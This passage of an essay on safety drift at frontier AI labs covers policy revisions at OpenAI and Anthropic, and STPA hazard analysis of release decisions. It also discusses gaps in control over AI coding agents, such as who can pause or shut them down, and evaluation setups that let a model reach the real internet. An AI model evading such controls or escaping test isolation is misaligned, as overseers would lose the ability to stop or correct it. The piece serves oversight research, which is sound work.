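Leike's own words support reading his departure as the result of a strategic disagreement. He and OpenAI's leaders differed over priorities, and a company that moves resources from theory to testing may believe the change improves safety. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought in 2024 that the focus on AI as a threat to humanity was overhyped. If they were right, OpenAI lost little by shrinking its work on that threat, though AI's progress since then has made their view harder to defend.

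Some of the people who left also had attractive jobs to go to. John Schulman, another co-founder who worked on alignment, moved to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work, joined the same startup. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 falling to 16 would be easier to interpret if compared with turnover among OpenAI's other researchers, whom rivals were also recruiting.

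Part of the record also reflects reorganization, and closing a team does not necessarily stop its work. Some Superalignment staff continued similar work on other teams, and OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and placed governance under one Safety Advisory Group. However, a dispersed group may find it harder to defend a budget, and outsiders find it harder to see whether anyone is still responsible for the original goal.

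Contented employees have no reason to write a resignation thread, so the public record looks worse than opinion inside the company. OpenAI's exit agreements had the opposite effect, because until May 2024 departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would fix it. The exit terms make it hard to interpret Sutskever's farewell, in which he said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe AGI. After Robinson's essay, some readers demanded that people who leave on grounds of conscience disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. Disclosure would help, but it would not show that a wealthy critic is wrong, because wealth can also free someone to speak.

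### Do policies follow safety evidence or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that relies less on personal testimony. Labs publish and revise policies that set out which safeguards a model needs at a given capability threshold. If a lab is learning, its revisions would follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the thresholds. If it is drifting, they would follow competitors' moves, with more permissive wording and firmer provisions for adjusting to competition.

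OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives some support to the charge of drift. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the provision allows OpenAI to adjust to competition, which is the test's criterion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". It had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

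Other changes look more like learning. The new version explained in more detail who makes safety decisions and how. The timing is consistent with either learning or lowered safety goals. A week before the new version's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, which a spokesperson called unfair. The day before the release, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

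The evidence from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similarly mixed. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever competitors did. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and gave up the unconditional pause. Competition was one of its stated reasons, since pausing alone might let less careful developers take the lead. But Anthropic also said it had learned from experience that its capability thresholds were harder to apply than it expected, and it added regular risk reports and outside review.

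The test is hard to apply to causes as well as wording. Competitors release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release, and safety findings are nearly as frequent. A competitor's release can even be relevant to safety, because if a dangerous capability is already freely available, one more model with the same capability may add little risk. Reasoning that is sound for each lab can still be bad for all of them together, because if every lab measures itself against the least careful one, that lab sets the standard.

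Revisions are also only part of a lab's behaviour. Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) noted that OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns, and The News International reported a pause in training. Both reports came within months of the Hugging Face incident. A company that only lowered its safety goals would not have done either, although a single delay under heavy public scrutiny does not show that the higher standard will last.

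### Drift without a mature standard

One objection to this whole argument is that NASA and Boeing had decades of engineering practice to depart from, whereas frontier labs are young and have no mature standard. When a lab drops an early rule, it may be correcting a bad guess. Barkett and colleagues accept that the standards are immature but think this increases the danger.

A lab's own promises provide a partial answer. The promise of 20% of compute set an amount and a time limit. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI also committed to publishing safety evaluations of its frontier models when it launched them. Critics can ask what happened to such promises without first agreeing on how safe a lab should be. The answer can show whether *G* has moved, but to show that *S* has fallen as well, critics need evidence about the models and safeguards themselves.

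A lab that drops a promise because it was a bad guess should be able to say what it learned and what will serve the same purpose. If it dropped the promise to test specially trained models, for example, it would need to show that other tests catch the same dangers.

### Goals anchored outside the lab

Marais recommends setting absolute safety goals, perhaps based on an external standard, so that managers cannot quietly adjust them. In the model, this pushes *b* towards zero. She says this works only if organizations keep to the standard, either willingly or because inspections, audits or penalties make them. Her example is nuclear power, where government regulators impose minimum standards.

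AI labs have sometimes resisted this kind of anchor. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety requirements on the most powerful models. Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the governor later vetoed it. Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition a betrayal of the plan "that we had as of 2022", in which voluntary commitments would serve as a template for regulation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international consensus on AI safety research, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They argue that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for using them.

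In his Senate testimony, Saunders asked for an anchor of this kind when he called for rules that require outside parties to test models before and after release and to share the results. He also supported an independent oversight organization.

Unlike a lab's private policy, a common testing requirement would also bind competitors, and so reduce the production pressure that makes lowering a safety goal attractive. But somebody still has to set the safety goal by deciding which test results are good enough. If each lab decides for itself, that goal can erode even if the tests don't change. Because the technology changes quickly, an outside standard will also need revising, and the regulator will have to judge whether a proposed change reflects new evidence or impatience.

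## How STPA turns a story about drift into things to check

The archetypes show which way an organization may be drifting. To check for drift at a particular lab, someone has to know which decisions could become unsafe, who makes them, and what would reveal a change. Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), produces a list of these.

### Safety as a control problem

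STPA builds on STAMP, Leveson's accident model, in which an organization stays safe by enforcing constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller (a person, a committee or a piece of software) enforces each constraint. It acts on a process, receives feedback about the result, and relies on a "process model", its picture of the process's current state. Leveson (2015) argues in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that accidents in complex systems often happen because this picture is wrong. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the local BP manager believed that cement had sealed the well and ordered the drilling mud removed. The rig had few sensors that could have shown him his mistake.

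In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Complacency and eroding safety goals damage different items on this list (this comparison is an illustration, not Dobbe's). Complacent managers have a faulty model because they think the risk has fallen. Managers who let a safety goal erode may understand the risk and still enforce a weaker constraint.

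One kind of damage can cause the other. At Bhopal, according to Leveson, the plant stopped refrigerating its tanks of toxic chemical, probably to save money. Someone also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning that the tanks were heating up.

### The four steps, applied to a release

Suppose that at an invented lab, a committee of executives decides whether to release each new model.

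The first step is to define losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable, such as deaths caused with the model's help. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The hazard should be something the lab can control, such as a model being in use with safeguards too weak for its capabilities, rather than a criminal's attempt to misuse the model. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must match the model's capabilities for as long as it is in use.

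The second step is to draw the control structure. The board sets policy and appoints the executives. The committee can approve, delay or withdraw a model, and engineers carry out its decisions. The committee's feedback includes test results from evaluators before a release, reports of misuse from a monitoring team afterwards, and sales figures and news of competitors from product managers. If the committee sees sales figures every day but safety results only once per release, a weakness is already visible in the drawing.

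In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each action in the drawing could create a hazard.

| How the action can be unsafe | Approving a release | Halting or withdrawing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The committee holds back an update that would repair a weak safeguard. | Tests reveal a dangerous capability, and nobody halts the release. |
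| Given when hazardous | The committee approves a model with inadequate safeguards. | The committee withdraws a model that hospitals depend on, without notice. |
| Given too early or too late | Approval comes before the evaluators have finished. | The halt comes after criminals have used the model. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Approval stays in force after users learn to bypass the safeguards. | The committee lifts the halt before anyone has confirmed the repair. |

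The hospital example involves a different hazard, the sudden loss of a service that people's safety depends on, so the analysts would add it to their list. The last row is easy to miss because people tend to think of a release as a single event. The constraint requires the lab to keep checking that its approval is still justified.

The fourth step is to find scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. Take approval that comes before the evaluators have finished.

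In a complacency scenario, five earlier models caused no visible harm, so the committee cuts the testing team and tells it to examine only what is new. The smaller team finds fewer problems, which the committee takes as further evidence of safety. When a product manager asks for an earlier release date, nobody sees a reason to refuse. An investigator could check which tests the lab has dropped, what evidence it had for dropping them, and how many problems evaluators found per hour of testing.

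In an eroding-goals scenario, everyone agrees that testing takes six weeks. A competitor then announces a model, and the committee accepts four weeks as an exception. At the next release, planners start from four weeks. The committee tells the board that all required tests are complete, which is true only because the requirement has shrunk. An investigator could compare the current requirement with the original one and find out who approved the change.

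Both scenarios end in the same premature approval, but they need different remedies. Better information might correct a complacent committee. The committee that let its goal erode already had the information, so a better safeguard would be to have someone outside the committee approve any change in the testing period.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A safety analysis depends on assumptions about how people will build and use a system. Drift can make those assumptions false while the analysis stays unchanged. Leveson therefore proposes writing down each assumption and monitoring it. In this approach, a leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is becoming dangerously weak.

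One of her examples is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Its designers assumed there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Many of the system's calculations depend on this figure, so someone has to watch traffic levels and have the calculations redone if the limit no longer holds. An indicator tied to a specific assumption has a clear meaning, which a large collection of general statistics may lack. NASA's shuttle program was gathering 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped predict the accident.

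The invented lab might monitor three assumptions:

- Evaluators have the final version of a model for at least six weeks before the release decision. The indicator is the actual number of days, counted again from zero if engineers change the model.
- The head of safety can halt a release without anyone else's consent. The indicators are the results of rehearsals and a record of every halt that someone requested, refused or overruled.
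- Reviewers have time to investigate every serious warning. The indicators are the number of warnings per reviewer and the age of the oldest unresolved one.

Leveson distinguishes "shaping actions", which keep an assumption true, from "hedging actions", which prepare for its failure. For the first assumption, a shaping action would be to lock the release system until the six weeks have passed. A hedging action would be to release the model to a small group first, so that the lab could withdraw it quickly. The lab should also decide in advance which changes will make it reconsider the six-week period, since a much more capable model may take longer to test.

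Someone also has to act on the indicators. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit recorded most of the practices that led directly to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure the plant corrected them.

A lab could extend the power to halt a release well beyond the head of safety. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues) discusses the rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. The rule works because aborting almost always leads to a safe state, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another plane. By analogy, a lab could safely let many employees delay a release, but withdrawing a model already in wide use requires knowing more about who depends on it.

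### Repairing a part or changing the structure

A control structure also helps show whether a lab has stopped at a quick repair, as in the archetype of fixing symptoms rather than root causes.

For example, a misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations connected Claude to the real internet. Correcting the setting was urgent, but it would not explain who was supposed to confirm that the test was isolated, or how that person would have learned that it was not. A structural change might require someone outside the evaluation team to confirm the isolation before a test can start. Leveson recommends a complete review of the safety engineering process whenever a hazard occurs that engineers thought they had prevented, even if no accident follows.

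OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident included both kinds of change. Tighter isolation strengthened the barriers that had failed. Extra monitoring gave the company new feedback, but this improves control only if someone has the duty and power to stop a test when monitoring reveals a problem.

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, denies that accidents have a root cause and says investigators should find out why the whole control structure failed to prevent the loss. The archetype still makes sense if "root causes" means the several weak or missing controls behind an incident. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that CAST, Leveson's companion method for investigating accidents, uses the same kind of diagram as STPA. A lab that had already carried out an STPA could therefore start its investigation sooner.

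### What analysts have found in AI

Dobbe's chapter introduced many of these ideas to AI governance. It draws seven lessons from Leveson's work, including that systems migrate towards higher risk in predictable ways and that leading indicators can detect this migration. Dobbe argues from past cases, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and does not test the method on a new system. He also warns that it would be naive to expect these strategies to transfer straightforwardly to AI.

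Other early work concerned AI systems in general, not frontier labs. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports preliminary discussions with machine-learning practitioners, which suggested that engineers could adapt STPA to social and ethical risks. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon examined how to adapt STPA's steps to AI.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes in the fourth step. It applies them to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The paper covers a simple control loop and does not fully address systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training, both of which matter at a frontier lab.

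The study closest to the subject of drift is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026). It uses company safety frameworks, risk reports and laws to model a generic frontier lab that uses an AI agent to write its own code, then applies three methods to that model.

With STECA, a relative of STPA for analysing a system's early design documents, they mapped 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

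- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The published documents also named an officer who could authorize temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with equivalent authority to reduce a model's use. Labs may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly, but outsiders cannot currently verify even basic assumptions, such as who can halt a model.

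Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to identify ways a correct decision could come too late. For example, safety staff might recognize that they need to shut down an AI agent but lose time to an internal approval procedure, or the warning might reach them late.

The third method, FRAM, examines how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe a pattern they call "correlated control drift". The same policies govern developers, the AI agent, code review and monitoring, so pressure to work faster can weaken all four at once. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of AI-written code grows. Several layers of protection may then miss the same problem. This pattern resembles the archetypes more closely than anything else in these studies, but they predicted it from a model and had no operational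 data to show whether it happens.

The suggested measures are the number and age of exceptions, and the amount of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. Labs would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

A small team can carry out such an analysis. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects, and had they done the analysis at the outset, Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment was made in hindsight and concerns reliability, not AI safety. When Mylius wrote, AI companies' safety frameworks described workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius recommends a similar trial at these companies, in which one or two people would analyse a single threat and compare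 their findings with what the company already knew. That comparison would be better evidence of the method's value than another analysis of public documents.

### Weaknesses of the method

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is. Leveson avoids such estimates because they have often been badly wrong. She cites Boeing's 787, which was assumed to have one battery problem per 10 million flight hours but had two in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. She wants analysts to consider only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This guards against false precision, but a lab that finds 50 gaps still has to decide which to close first. Carlucci and colleagues left the ranking of the gaps they found to people with access to a company's incident records.

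The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents. Recording each choice lets critics challenge it, but doesn't show who is right. Company staff have better access than outsiders but may be reluctant to draw a control structure that reflects badly on their managers. Embedded assessors could help by drawing a separate one.

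A deeper difficulty is that analysts must be able to specify the hazards. They can easily write that safeguards must match a model's capabilities, but if nobody can measure those capabilities well, it is hard to tell when the safeguards don't match. STPA can show that this feedback is missing but cannot supply it. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would work for AI as capable as people or more so.

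A lab could also complete every step and change nothing. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn against treating safety culture like an operating system that engineers can install. Permission to object achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to accept the consequences of acting on objections. They point to experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the dissent as a formality. A safety review without the power to stop a release has the same weakness. They give a more encouraging example from software reliability, where some companies agree in advance how much service failure they will tolerate and delay new features once they exceed it. Managers can often override the limit, but the companies deliberately make this difficult.

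Kroll and colleagues also draw on research into "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have good safety records despite dangerous work. Leveson has long disputed this research. She and her colleagues argue that it confuses reliability with safety, since a system can cause an accident even when every part works exactly as specified. They also object that researchers chose organizations with good records and then credited those records to the practices they found there. Those organizations used stable, well-understood technology, and safety seldom conflicted with their main purpose, at least in peacetime.

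A frontier lab has neither advantage. Its situation is closer to that of the space shuttle, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) presents as the opposite extreme. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed flights despite potential problems it had not fully resolved. Dulac and colleagues do not regard the recommended practices as bad in themselves, so the practical disagreement is narrower than the theoretical one. A lab can copy the habit of investigating small anomalies, for example, but the carriers' safety record is weak evidence that the habit will be enough when the technology changes with every release.
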